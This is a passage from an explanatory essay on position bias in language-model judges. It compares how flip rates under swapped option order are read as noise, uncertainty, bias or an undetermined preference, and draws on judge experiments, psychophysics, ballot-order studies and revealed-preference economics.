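| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
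| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

In both collections, every judge was more consistent on far pairs than on close ones. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders on 66 percent of close CLEAR pairs and 96 percent of far ones.

Overall consistency was a poor guide to how well a judge ranked the texts. Brocai and Becker scored each judge by the rank correlation between its ranking and the human one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two are unrelated. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini were consistent on 78 and 80 percent of all pairs, but their rankings correlated with the teachers' at 0.69 and 0.83. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22 percent and reached 0.68, not significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano.

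Brocai and Becker then tested which measure of consistency correlated with accurate rankings across the twelve combinations of judge and collection. Consistency on far pairs had a correlation of +0.897. The correlations were weaker for consistency over all pairs (+0.559), consistency on close pairs (+0.245) and the share of flips to the first slot (+0.126), and none of these three was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

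The sample is small, with twelve points from only six judges, each counted twice. All the judges are small models, and both collections come from schools. Part of the result is also true almost by definition, because the human ratings define which pairs are far, and a judge that flips on many far pairs can't be following those ratings closely. Still, the result gives a practical reason to care about where a judge flips as well as how often. Gemma-3-4B's few steady verdicts were enough to rank 200 texts about as well as a judge that was consistent more than three times as often.

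### Flips that all go the same way

The columns on the direction of flips are harder to explain by noise. If neither slot were favored, flips should split about evenly between them. Only GPT-5.4-nano on CLEAR comes near an even split, with 61 percent of its flips going to one slot. In nine of the twelve cases, at least 89 percent of the flips went to the same slot. Gemma-3-4B also flipped on 78 percent of CLEAR pairs, and noise alone can't push the flip rate in a forced choice above 50 percent.

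The four judges with open weights make the point more directly, because Brocai and Becker ran them deterministically. Each would return the same verdict if it saw the same prompt again. The only thing that changed between the two prompts was the order, so every one of those judges' flips came from the order and none came from random sampling. (OpenAI's models did not allow fully deterministic output, so theirs may include some noise.)

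Brocai and Becker's theory concerns a judge that changes its verdict from one run to the next, but their experiment measures what happens when the two texts swap places. The practical conclusion still holds, since a flip counts as a tie once both orders go into the ranking, and a false tie between two nearly equal texts does little damage. However, the description of those flips as expected noise does not hold, because the theory concerns repeated runs rather than swaps.

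An uncertain judge could follow a fixed rule for the cases it can't decide, such as naming the emperor listed first, instead of choosing at random. Flips would then concentrate on close pairs and mostly favor one slot, as they do in most of the table. But the rule would have to change with the task, because GPT-5.4-mini sent 97 percent of its flips to the first slot on the reading passages and 3 percent on the essays. In the units of the earlier model, its pull went from about +1.7 to −1.7. Both Ministral models also reversed direction.

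The prompts asked different questions, which may explain the reversal. On CLEAR the judge chose the text that was easier for students, and on ASAP it chose the better essay. If a text seemed slightly more sophisticated when it came second, a judge would lean toward the first slot on CLEAR and the second on ASAP. Brocai and Becker did not test this, and neither Gemma model reversed. If the explanation is right, the order changes how good the texts look to the judge, so it does more than break ties that the evidence left open.

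### Taking the evidence away

A more direct test of the uncertainty view keeps the options the same and removes the information the rater needs to tell them apart. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) did this with 7,609 questions in Italian. Each question came with a passage containing the right answer, and a language model had written a plausible wrong answer. Five models chose between the two answers in both orders, first with the passage and then without it.

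The order of the options had a larger effect in all five models when they didn't have the passage. With the passage, moving the right answer from the first slot to the second changed accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points in four models and by 9.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the change was 3.3 to 15.3 points in the same four and 37.4 points in Llama.

This is the best evidence that order effects can come from uncertainty and not only from indifference. Without the passage, the models had less information about which option was correct, but the options were the same and one was still right and the other wrong. Two details weaken the comparison slightly. The instructions also changed, from choosing the correct answer to choosing the one that seemed most correct or plausible. And Llama's figure is unreliable, because in one of the two orders it gave 2,026 replies that were neither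 "A" nor "B".

Labruna and colleagues use "high uncertainty" for a third condition, in which both answers were irrelevant to the question. Order effects were larger again, from 17.9 to 54.0 points, and some models gave invalid replies to about a quarter of the questions. But a model can't be unsure which answer is right when neither is. This condition has more to do with how models handle a question that has no good answer, so it shouldn't be treated as the highest level of uncertainty.

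The position the models favoured also varied here. Phi-4 did slightly better with the right answer first when it had the passage, but 12.4 points better with the right answer second when it didn't. Labruna and colleagues also tested the models on 14,346 pairs from WebGPT, a set of web-researched answers with human ratings, and four of the five models favoured the first answer. On 807 pairs of Reddit replies, one of which had changed the original poster's mind, all five favoured the second. Phi-4 picked the persuasive reply 82.0 percent of the time when it came second and 17.8 percent when it came first.

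Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often comes later, as a rebuttal or refinement. If so, position would be a kind of evidence, and someone who believed that later replies tend to be better would be right to consider it along with the content of the replies. In log-odds, the evidence from the texts and the evidence from the slot add together, as d and b do in the earlier model. The reasoning fails here only because an experimenter decided which reply came second, so position carried no information. Nothing in the study shows that the models reason this way, but if they did, that would explain why the favoured slot depends on the material.

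### An observer who has to guess

Researchers who study human perception have had a model of the undecided rater for some time. In a typical experiment, an observer sees two displays, one after the other, and says which contained a faint pattern or which was brighter. Observers who can't tell are usually told to guess. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes the process in three steps.

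1. Each display produces a sensation whose strength varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. The observer compares them, and D is the second sensation minus the first.
2. The observer has two boundaries. If D is below the lower one, the first display seems stronger, and if D is above the upper one, the second does. Anywhere between them, the observer is undecided.
3. In a forced choice, an undecided observer guesses, and the guesses may favour one slot.

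The order of the displays can matter if an undecided observer guesses one slot more often than the other. It can also matter if the undecided zone is off-centre, so that the observer needs a bigger difference to choose one slot than to choose the other.

Take the simple case where the zone is centred. Let u be the chance that the rater is undecided about x and y, and g the chance that a guess goes to the first slot. The rater chooses x on every trial where x clearly seems better, plus a share g of the undecided trials when x comes first and a share 1 − g when it comes second. Subtract one from the other and the clear cases cancel:

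P1 − P2 = u(2g − 1).

The effect of order is the amount of indecision multiplied by how lopsided the guesses are. It is therefore zero if the rater is never undecided (u = 0) or guesses evenly between the slots (g = ½). A lopsided order effect needs both uncertainty and a habit of favoring one slot, so the two are parts of the same explanation here.

For example, suppose x clearly seems better on 30 percent of trials and y on 10 percent, and the rater is undecided on the other 60 percent and guesses the first slot nine times in ten. The rater chooses x 84 percent of the time when x is first and 36 percent when it is second. If the two answers are independent, about 60 percent of swaps produce a flip, and in about nine in ten of those flips the rater chooses the first slot both times. This happens even though the rater favors the first slot only when undecided.

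People show such order effects, and the direction varies from person to person. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed an experiment in which three observers tried to detect a faint striped patch in one of two successive displays, over 884 to 915 trials each. The observers could answer "undecided". When the patch moved from the first display to the second, the curve relating correct answers to the patch's contrast shifted one way for one observer, the opposite way for another, and not at all for the third. None of the observers had to guess, so in the model the shifts come from undecided zones that were off-centre. Letting people answer "undecided" therefore removes lopsided guesses but not every effect of order.

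*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment that deliberately shifted an observer's answers. The observer judged whether the middle one of three blobs sat above or below the line through the other two. When unsure, the observer guessed normally in one condition and answered "up" in the other. The second rule shifted the whole response curve toward "up" without changing its slope. The shift appeared even where the displacement was large, as it would if the observer had moved the boundary between "up" and "down". Someone who saw only the answers could have concluded that the observer perceived the blobs as higher than they were, although only the rule for answering when unsure had changed.

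### What forced choices cannot reveal

The same ambiguity affects any set of forced choices. The rater in the example above chose x 84 percent of the time in one order and 36 percent in the other. A rater who is never undecided, with a value gap of 0.54 and a pull of 1.12 toward the first slot, would produce the same percentages. More repetitions would measure the two percentages more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

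García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found this problem in real data. Two observers compared the length of a vertical line with that of a horizontal one, with 100 trials in each order at every length. Researchers already knew that orientation affects how long a line looks, so a model with no such effect should have fitted badly. It did fit very badly when the observers could answer "undecided". When they had to choose, the same model fitted well if it allowed for indecision, and failed only if it assumed that the observers were never undecided. The forced choices could not show whether that assumption was true, so they could not establish that orientation had an effect.

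The indecision model can also be applied to the Italian questions, on the assumption that Gemma-3-12B answers some of them correctly in either order and guesses on the rest. With the passage, its accuracy was 91.8 percent when the right answer came first and 90.7 percent when it came second, which would mean that it guessed on 17.5 percent of the questions and picked the first slot in 53 percent of those guesses. Without the passage, its accuracy was 69.5 and 66.2 percent, which would mean that it guessed on 64 percent of the questions and again picked the first slot in 53 percent of its guesses. On this account, the effect of order tripled only because Gemma guessed nearly four times as often.

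Phi-4 fits less well. By the same arithmetic, the share of its guesses that went to the first slot fell from 53 percent with the passage to 40 percent without it. The assumption also favors both models because it rules out confident wrong answers, which accuracy in the two orders can't distinguish from guesses.

The results for Brocai and Becker's judges can be read even more simply. If a deterministic judge always picks the same slot when it can't decide, its flip rate is the share of pairs on which it can't decide. On this reading, Gemma-3-12B, which had 99 percent of its flips on CLEAR go to the first slot, was undecided on about 43 percent of close pairs and 4 percent of far ones. But it would have given the same verdicts if it had detected a difference in every pair and its pull toward the first slot had been larger than that difference on 43 percent of the close pairs and 4 percent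 of the far ones.

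## The view that a flip means position bias

On this view, an option's position itself affects the choice. A rater who thinks y is better can still choose x because x came first. After the swap, the rater chooses y, again because it came first. In one of the two orders, the rater has therefore chosen the option they think is worse, and a developer who asks in only one order can't tell whether that choice is the one in the training data.

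This view holds that a flip happens because an option's position overrides the rater's real preference. That is a stronger claim than the other two views make, since they say position determines the choice only when the rater has no preference or can't work out which option is better. High flip rates and flips that mostly favor one position are easy to find, but they aren't enough to establish this view without evidence that the rater had a preference on the pairs that flipped.

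Researchers have interpreted flips as position bias for nearly as long as they have used language models as judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges agreed well with people but also favoured certain positions, longer answers and their own writing. In a paper that circulated the same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed that changing the order of the responses can change which model ranks higher. Researchers now often call any mismatch between the two orders "position bias", whether or not the rater had a preference to override. Feng and colleagues did so for their three small models.

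### How often noise alone can flip a choice

Noise alone can flip a forced choice at most half the time. That limit came out of the model with two quantities, but it doesn't depend on it. Suppose a rater picks its preferred option with probability p each time, independently, whatever the order. It flips if it picks the preferred option and then the other one, or the other one and then the preferred option. Each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so

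chance of a flip = 2p(1 − p).

If a rater picks a given option with probability p in either order, and the two choices are independent, the chance of a flip is 2p(1 − p). This is 18 percent at p = 0.9 and 42 percent at p = 0.7. Since p(1 − p) equals ¼ − (p − ½)², the chance is largest at p = ½, where it is 50 percent. The average over pairs with different values of p can't exceed 50 percent either, so a higher flip rate in forced choices means that the order had some effect.

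Awuni and colleagues applied this test to four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. This gave 9,312 judgments, or 4,656 swaps. In 55.4 percent of the swaps, the judge named a different winner in each order. The rate was 78.8 percent for Gemma, 53.4 for Yi, 47.3 for Llama and 42.1 for Qwen. The judges could declare a tie, but they did so only 3.4 percent of the time on average, far too rarely to explain Gemma's rate. The study is recent, but its rates describe old models, since all four families date from 2024.

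Awuni and colleagues conclude that Gemma and Yi must be following the order to some extent, and that the flip rates of Llama and Qwen could come from noise or from a milder bias. But noise would split the flips evenly between the two slots, and the limit ignores which slot they go to. Another figure in the study helps show this. Across the panel, the judges chose the first answer 77.8 percent of the time. A swap without a flip contributes one first-slot choice and one second-slot choice, so it can't move that figure away from 50 percent. To raise it to 77.8 percent, flips to the first slot must outnumber flips to the second by about 55.6 percent of all swaps. That difference is about equal to the total number of flips, allowing for ties and rounding, so nearly every flip must have gone to the first slot, including those by Llama and Qwen.

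So the order caused the flips, but it may not have overridden anything. An indifferent rater who takes the first slot with probability q will flip whenever it takes the same slot twice, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)².

The flip rate of a rater with no preferences is never below one half, and it approaches 1 as the rater's habit of taking the first answer gets stronger. Awuni and colleagues point out that such a rater would match Gemma's flip rate if it took the first answer 88 percent of the time. The same formula gives 63 percent for Yi, but the description doesn't fit Yi. Such a rater would choose the second slot in about a quarter of its flips, and the panel's totals are too low to include that many. Yi looks more like a judge that follows the content on a little under half of the pairs and takes the first answer on the rest. The flip rate can't show whether Yi had a preference on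 those remaining pairs.

One result hints that judges had preferences on some of the pairs that flipped. *Who Judges Matters* mainly examines whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Over all pairs, they gave those answers 6.7 percentage points more support than other answers. On the steady pairs, where the judge named the same winner in both orders, the difference was 21.1 points. Judges may have leaned toward their own family on the flipped pairs too, with the effect of position masking that preference. But the steady pairs may be the ones where the judges' preferences were strongest, and the mix of judges differs too, since Qwen supplied many more steady pairs than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues warn that 21.1 is neither a corrected estimate nor a bound. Showing that position overrode a preference requires evidence from the flipped pairs.

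### Looking for a preference under the flip

The paint-colour experiment by Yin and colleagues was designed to find that evidence. They separate two things that a habit of choosing the first slot might be: a way of breaking ties, which does little harm, and a distortion, in which the order reverses a strict preference. To tell them apart, they ask the same question many times in both orders, at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, and sort each pair into one of three classes:

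- The preference for x is *robust* if the model picks x in both orders at temperature 0 and picks x more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is *fragile* if the slot decides at temperature 0, so that each option wins half the time, but x wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is *indifferent* if each option wins half the time at both temperatures.

Yin and colleagues illustrate a fragile preference with made-up utilities. A model assigns 5 to a and 5.1 to b, and whichever option comes first gets a boost of 0.2. The model then picks a when a comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 against 5). At temperature 0 it always picks the first option, just as an indifferent model with the same boost would.

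Adding noise, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, to the utility of the first option makes the preference for b visible. With a first, a wins unless the noise falls below −0.1, so it wins 62.5 percent of the time. With b first, b wins unless the noise falls below −0.3, so it wins 87.5 percent of the time. Over both orders, b wins 62.5 percent of the choices. The model still flips on about 59 percent of swaps, so the noise doesn't remove the bias, but the first option no longer wins every time.

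In the real experiment, each model had to answer with the name of the colour, so an attraction to the letter "A" can't explain the results. At temperature 0, the slot determined almost every answer. The table shows the results at temperature 1 for one pair of colours in each tier of quality. The slot figures come from 100 comparisons per pair and the colour figures from 600, half in each order.

| Model | Tier | First slot chosen | Colour chosen more often | Share | Significant at 5% |
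|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ideal | 98% | Aqua Mist over Soft Sky Blue | 53% | no |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fair | 89% | Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow | 56% | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 31% | Eggshell White over Antique White | 55% | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harsh | 21% | Onyx over Obsidian | 56% | yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Ideal | 73% | Sky Blue over Robin's Egg Blue | 54% | yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Fair | 15% | Pistachio over Pale Periwinkle | 51% | no |
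| Claude 3 Haiku | Plain | 20% | Pale Linen over Oyster | 64% | yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Harsh | 15% | Black over Hot Pink | 61% | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Ideal | 72% | Light Blue over Robin's Egg Blue | 53% | no |
| Llama 3 8B | Fair | 86% | Creamy Yellow over Light Yellow | 54% | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 60% | Beige over Off-White | 52% | no |
| Llama 3 8B | Harsh | 16% | Hot Pink over Burgundy | 65% | yes |

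Eight of the twelve pairs show a significant preference. By chance, twelve tests at the 5 percent level would produce fewer than one such result on average, and five of the eight remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. On those pairs, then, the model leaned toward one colour even though it always chose the same slot at temperature 0.

Most of the leans look small, but a split can understate the preference behind it. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's two figures for Pale Linen and Oyster together imply that it chose Pale Linen about 34 percent of the time when Pale Linen came first and 94 percent when it came second. In the model with two quantities, that is a value gap of about 1.0 and a pull of about 1.7 toward the second slot. Without the pull, Claude 3 Haiku would choose Pale Linen roughly three times in four, but at temperature 0 it takes Oyster whenever Oyster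 comes second. This is close to the biased rater described at the start, with a real preference and a slot effect large enough to outweigh it.

Yin and colleagues found the same thing less often with résumés, where there was a significant preference in five of twelve pairs. In the clearest case, Llama 3 8B chose one mediocre résumé over another 66 to 34.

They also tested the effect of gender by attaching women's and men's names to the same résumés, exchanging the names so that neither group had the better material. On the second-best tier of résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 67 percent of the time at temperature 1, but this rose to 94 percent when she came second and fell to 41 percent when she came first. The lean toward women is itself a bias, but the experiment measured it separately from the effect of position, which was strong enough to produce a majority for the man when the woman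 came first. Overall, order had a larger effect than gender in all three models.

These results establish that a slot can override a preference, but not how often it does. Yin and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither option won consistently at temperature 0. This selection favoured near-ties, which makes the eight preferences more impressive, but it also means that eight out of twelve isn't an estimate for ordinary comparisons. Because all the preferences they found are on close pairs, where judges' flips concentrate, the results don't suggest that the slot often outweighs a large gap between the options.

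### Does sampling reveal a preference or create one?

A sceptic could say that a model run at temperature 0 has no preference beyond the answers it gives, and that the 56–44 split appears only because someone turned up the randomness. The way temperature works mostly supports Yin and colleagues here. At any temperature T above zero, the sampler divides the log-odds that the model has already computed by T. If d and b are the gap and pull at temperature 1, the chances of choosing x in the two orders become

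σ((d + b) / T) and σ((d − b) / T).

Their average is above one half exactly when d is positive, at any temperature above zero. Raising the temperature therefore can't give an indifferent model a preference or reverse an existing preference. It lets a difference already in the probabilities show up in the output.

But those probabilities can reflect more than a judgment of the colours. The models had to write out a colour's name, and a model may be slightly more likely to write a common word than an unusual one, whatever it is choosing for. Claude 3 Haiku's lean toward black over hot pink for a child's room might be a considered view of interior design, or it might be a lean toward the word "Black". Sampling would show the lean in either case. The experiment has no control for this, such as a question that offers the same two names but doesn't depend on which colour is more suitable.

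Another problem is that, by the definition, a model is indifferent only if its answers at temperature 1 split exactly evenly, and hardly any pair of different words will have exactly equal probabilities. With 600 answers, a 56–44 split is significant and a 51–49 split isn't, but with 60,000 answers both would be. The result of "eight of twelve" therefore depends partly on how many times Yin and colleagues asked.

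A strong pull toward one position can hide a preference even at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini took the first of the two ideal colours 98 percent of the time. With a pull that strong, a value gap of 1, about the same as Claude 3 Haiku's gap for Pale Linen, would produce a split of only about 52 to 48, which 600 answers can't reliably detect. The résumés include more extreme cases. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two top-tier résumés essentially every time at temperature 1, and the test recorded a 50–50 split, as it would for any model that always takes the first slot, whatever its preferences. Results like these belong with the undetermined pairs, not the indifferent ones.

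Yin and colleagues also suggest that if a model chooses one option 60 percent of the time in one pair and another option 80 percent of the time in a different pair, the second preference is stronger. That follows only if the position bias is the same in both pairs, because averaging over the two orders doesn't measure how strong a preference is.

### A pull that changes sides

The table also shows that all three models favoured the first slot for the best colours and the second slot for the worst, though they switched at different points. The shift was sharper for résumés. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first résumé 100 percent of the time in the top tier, then 23, 3 and 0 percent in the tiers below.

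These models all came out in 2024, but Yin and colleagues repeated the colour comparisons with Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model from 2025. It chose the first colour 91 percent of the time in the best tier and 16, 4 and 2 percent in the others. The slot effect was therefore not confined to small models. Yin and colleagues did not repeat the 600-answer test of preference with this model, so the evidence that the slot overrode a preference comes only from the three older models.

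A single position term per judge misrepresents a judge that favours the first slot in some comparisons and the second in others. GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot 60 percent of the time on average across the four tiers of colours, but the figure for individual tiers ranged from 98 percent down to 21. Pooling the tiers would suggest a mild preference for the first slot, which understates the preference in the best tier and gets its direction wrong in the two worst.

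It also means that a fixed bonus for the first slot, as in the example with utilities of 5 and 5.1, is too simple. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard of quality learned in training, so that an option above the standard gains from coming first and an option below it loses. They admit that this doesn't easily extend to their experiments with three options, where GPT-4o-mini always took the middle one of three plain colours at temperature 0. But their explanation, unlike a rule for breaking ties, treats position as changing how good an option looks.

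Yin and colleagues propose treating a strong pull toward the first slot as a sign that both options are good, and a pull toward the second as a sign that both are poor. This idea needs much more support before anyone relies on it. Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini also switched which slot it favored, but between two collections of texts that came with different questions, so factors other than quality can also affect the pull.

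### How large the pull is in newer judges

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimated the pull for three judges, two of them newer than any that Yin and colleagues tested. They sampled 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset of summaries by 16 systems with ratings from experts and crowdworkers. They showed each pair in both orders at temperature 0 and allowed ties. They instructed the judges to output a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning.

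Their position coefficient, β, is positive for the first slot and negative for the second. Going from no bias to a bias of β changes the log-odds of a choice by 2β, so the pull b in the earlier formulas equals 2β.

| Judge | β | Pull b | Chance of taking the second of two equal summaries, ties aside | Pairs with second slot chosen twice | Pairs with first slot chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
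| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.7 | 99% | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.1 | 76% | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.11 | −0.2 | 55% | 68 | 38 |

All three estimates point to a bias toward the second slot, although the one for DeepSeek V4 Flash is compatible with no bias. The judges differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the same slot in both orders, whether first or second, on only 106. The bias doesn't follow the models' age, since GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three, falls in the middle.

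Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge in Ayyagari's pilot, where the same competing model won in both orders and Ayyagari concluded that there was no position bias. That pilot used different texts and a different question, and one of the two competing models was clearly weaker. Both results can be right, but together they show that finding no position bias in one comparison is little evidence that there will be none in another.

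The direction fits the pattern Yin and colleagues found, if the judges would rate most of these summaries as poor. That is plausible because the dataset dates from 2021 and its systems are much weaker than current models. But nobody has tested it, and the three judges differed greatly even though they compared the same summaries.

These figures show that the order decided most of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, since noise can explain little at temperature 0. They don't establish that the judge recognised the better summary and chose the other because of its slot. *BayesJudge* estimates a single value gap for each pair from the human ratings and all the judges together, so it doesn't estimate what Claude Haiku 4.5 would have preferred without the slot effect. Still, the experts and crowdworkers probably did favour one summary in many of the 794 pairs, so the judge's answers lost information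 that a user would want, which is a good reason to call it biased as an instrument.

### Voters and the order of names

Order also affects people's choices, and elections provide the largest body of evidence. Some places rotate or randomise the order of candidates on the ballot, so researchers can compare how the same candidate does in different positions.

Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties in 1992, where officials rotated the order of names from precinct to precinct. They found reliable order effects in 48 percent of the races. The advantage nearly always went to the candidate listed first and averaged 2.5 percent. It was larger when the ballot didn't show party affiliations, when the race had received little publicity, when no incumbent was running, and in counties where voters knew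 less about politics.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the random alphabet that California draws by lottery for each statewide election. Their data cover 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, they found that order affected minor-party candidates but had no detectable effect on major-party candidates. In primaries, where every candidate has the same party label, being listed first helped everyone. Major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points, and minor-party candidates gained much more in proportion to their usual vote. The largest overall effects, two to three points, were in nonpartisan races.

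The result for major-party candidates is disputed. An earlier study by Krosnick, Miller and Tichy found that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was 9.5 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai object that California draws only one random ordering of the alphabet per election and then rotates it through the districts in a fixed order, so the districts where a given candidate comes first may differ from the others in ways that affect the vote. Ho and Imai instead looked for patterns across many candidates and elections. They also attribute some of the large earlier estimates to testing many candidates at once.

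A few points can decide a close race. Ho and Imai calculate that order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primary races they examined. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests, and that in seven of those 71 the gain exceeded the winner's margin. Kellogg Insight reports that Meredith and Salant, who studied California's city council and school board elections, concluded that in one election out of ten the candidate listed first won only because of that position. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, also found an advantage for the candidate listed first and recommended rotating the names.

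This evidence supports a slot effect in people, but it gives little support to the claim that the slot overrides real preferences. Order matters most where voters know least, and Ho and Imai's figures show it hardly matters where voters know the candidates or the parties. We would expect this pattern if the slot mainly decides the votes of people who are uncertain or don't care. These data also can't show a flip, because each voter votes once, with one order. The effects are also tiny compared with those for the judges above, some of which moved by tens of points.

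Miller and Krosnick's theory predicts that people will shift from favouring the first option to favouring the last as the options get worse, much like the shift that Yin and colleagues present as unique to language models. They argue that people usually look for reasons to choose an option, and think hardest about the first ones they consider. This helps the names at the top of a ballot when voters can find something good to say about the candidates. If voters can think only of reasons to reject the candidates, the extra thought counts against the first name and helps the last. The Ohio results give little direct evidence of this shift towards the last name, because they nearly always favoured the first.

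Ho and Imai offer a different explanation, based on the effort of reading. A voter considers the names in order and stops when the likely benefit of considering another candidate is smaller than the effort it takes. Someone who stops at the first acceptable name might have preferred the third, but hasn't compared the two. Swapping those names would change the person's vote without overriding a preference, because the person hadn't formed one between them.

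## The view that a flip leaves the preference undetermined

Ho and Imai describe a hurried voter who takes the first acceptable name on the ballot and stops reading. Someone who saw only the vote could attribute it to preference, indifference or a mistake. Economists have worked out what an observer can conclude from such choices without a theory of how the person made them. When the choice between two options changes with their order, they conclude that neither option ranks above the other and that the two do not rank equally.

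### Choices that come with a frame

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. If someone takes x when y was available, x must be at least as good as y in that person's view. The inference assumes that the choice depends only on what was available, an assumption that Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, drop. They describe each choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A frame is something the chooser can observe that has no rational bearing on the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. A function c gives the option that the person chooses in each problem, so a flip looks like this:

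c({x, y}, x first) = x

c({x, y}, y first) = y

These two lines don't contradict each other, because they concern different problems. But an observer who ignores the frame and asks which options the person ever takes from {x, y} will find both, as they would for someone who doesn't mind which one they get.

Without further assumptions, Salant and Rubinstein show, any record of this kind could come from a chooser who depends on the frame. They need two conditions to get a ranking out of it:

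1. Each frame brings one ranking to mind, and the person takes the best available option according to that ranking.
2. If x wins from set A in some frame and from set B in some frame, then x also wins from A and B combined in some frame.

Under these conditions, a single ranking explains which options the person takes in at least one frame. It places x above y if the person takes x from the pair in every frame. The ranking can have gaps, including at any pair where the choice flips. A ranking without gaps requires a stronger second condition. If the person takes x from A in some frame and y from B in some frame, and A also contains y, then the person must take x from the combined set in some frame.

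Even a complete ranking recovered from a person's choices may not match their preferences. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a chooser takes the first option on a list whose value passes a threshold, or the last option if none passes. The recovered ranking has only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, so any two acceptable options look tied, even though the chooser may value one far more. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner who controlled the list would want to put the better options earlier, which would make no sense if the chooser were really indifferent.

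When there are only two options, this chooser takes the first slot if both are acceptable and the second slot if neither is. The models Yin and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern with colours and résumés. A judge that worked this way would flip on pairs it could rank if it compared them. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini's choices among three plain colours.

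In another example, a chooser notices options in a fixed order, considers only the first few, and takes the best of those. The frame is the number of options considered. The recovered ranking puts a above b only when a is both better and noticed earlier. Swapping the order of preference and the order of attention would give the same ranking, so an observer can't tell from it which is which.

### Ranking only what never reverses

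Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, ask what a policymaker should do for a person whose choices conflict. They rank x above y, written x P* y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and the frame. They include reversals caused by listing the options in a different order among the behaviours the rule can handle.

A rater who flips has chosen x when y was available and y when x was available, so neither option ranks above the other and the pair stays unranked.

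Bernheim and Rangel justify the rule by proving that it never overrules a choice. If a person chooses an option from a set, in any frame that counts, the rule ranks nothing else in that set above it. Any other rule with this property ranks only pairs that P* already ranks, so ranking a flipped pair means overruling one of the rater's two answers.

Applying the rule to judges raises two problems. The first is that "never" is a hard condition to meet for a model that samples its answers. At a temperature of 1, the less likely answer will eventually turn up on any close pair, so the more often someone asks, the fewer pairs the rule can rank. Taking the majority answer within each order first would be a sensible fix, since those repeats differ only by chance, but it isn't part of the rule. The second problem is that P* is guaranteed to be free of cycles only if the data include choices from larger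 sets, and judges usually compare only pairs. Bernheim and Rangel warn that with pairs alone, a can rank above b, b above c, and c above a.

The rule is more informative when there is a reason to disregard one of the frames. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses x after hearing about the options, but y after getting part of the information in writing. If the room was too dark to read easily, the first choice is the better guide. The case of a judge whose software cut off the end of the second text is similar. In an ordinary swap, however, neither order is a better guide to what the rater really thinks.

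Asking the rater which of its two answers to trust doesn't settle which option it prefers. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between choices is another choice made in another frame. They also reject using the answer that is more common across frames, partly because the person may understand the options best in a rare frame. That rule couldn't settle a flip between two slot orders anyway, since each option is chosen once.

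### Unranked is not the same as equal

Bernheim and Rangel use a separate relation for equality. Two options are equal if, whenever both are available, the person is willing to choose one exactly when they are willing to choose the other. A flipped pair fails this test, because the rater chose x and not y when x came first.

The difference matters as soon as there is a third option. Suppose a noiseless judge values texts x, y and z at 1, 2 and 3, and adds 1.5 to whichever text comes first. (Salant and Rubinstein use the same numbers for a person who favours a default option.)

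| Pair | Lower-valued text first | Higher-valued text first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x wins, 2.5 to 2 | y wins, 3.5 to 1 | flip |
| y and z | y wins, 3.5 to 3 | z wins, 4.5 to 2 | flip |
| x and z | z wins, 3 to 2.5 | z wins, 4.5 to 1 | z both times |

If a flip meant equality, x would equal y and y would equal z, so x would have to equal z. But the judge takes z over x in both orders. Leaving the flipped pairs unranked avoids the contradiction and keeps the one conclusion that the answers support, which is that z is better than x. A Bradley-Terry scale can't do this, because any two scores are either equal or in order. (Whether to leave such a pair unlabelled is a question for the section on training labels.)

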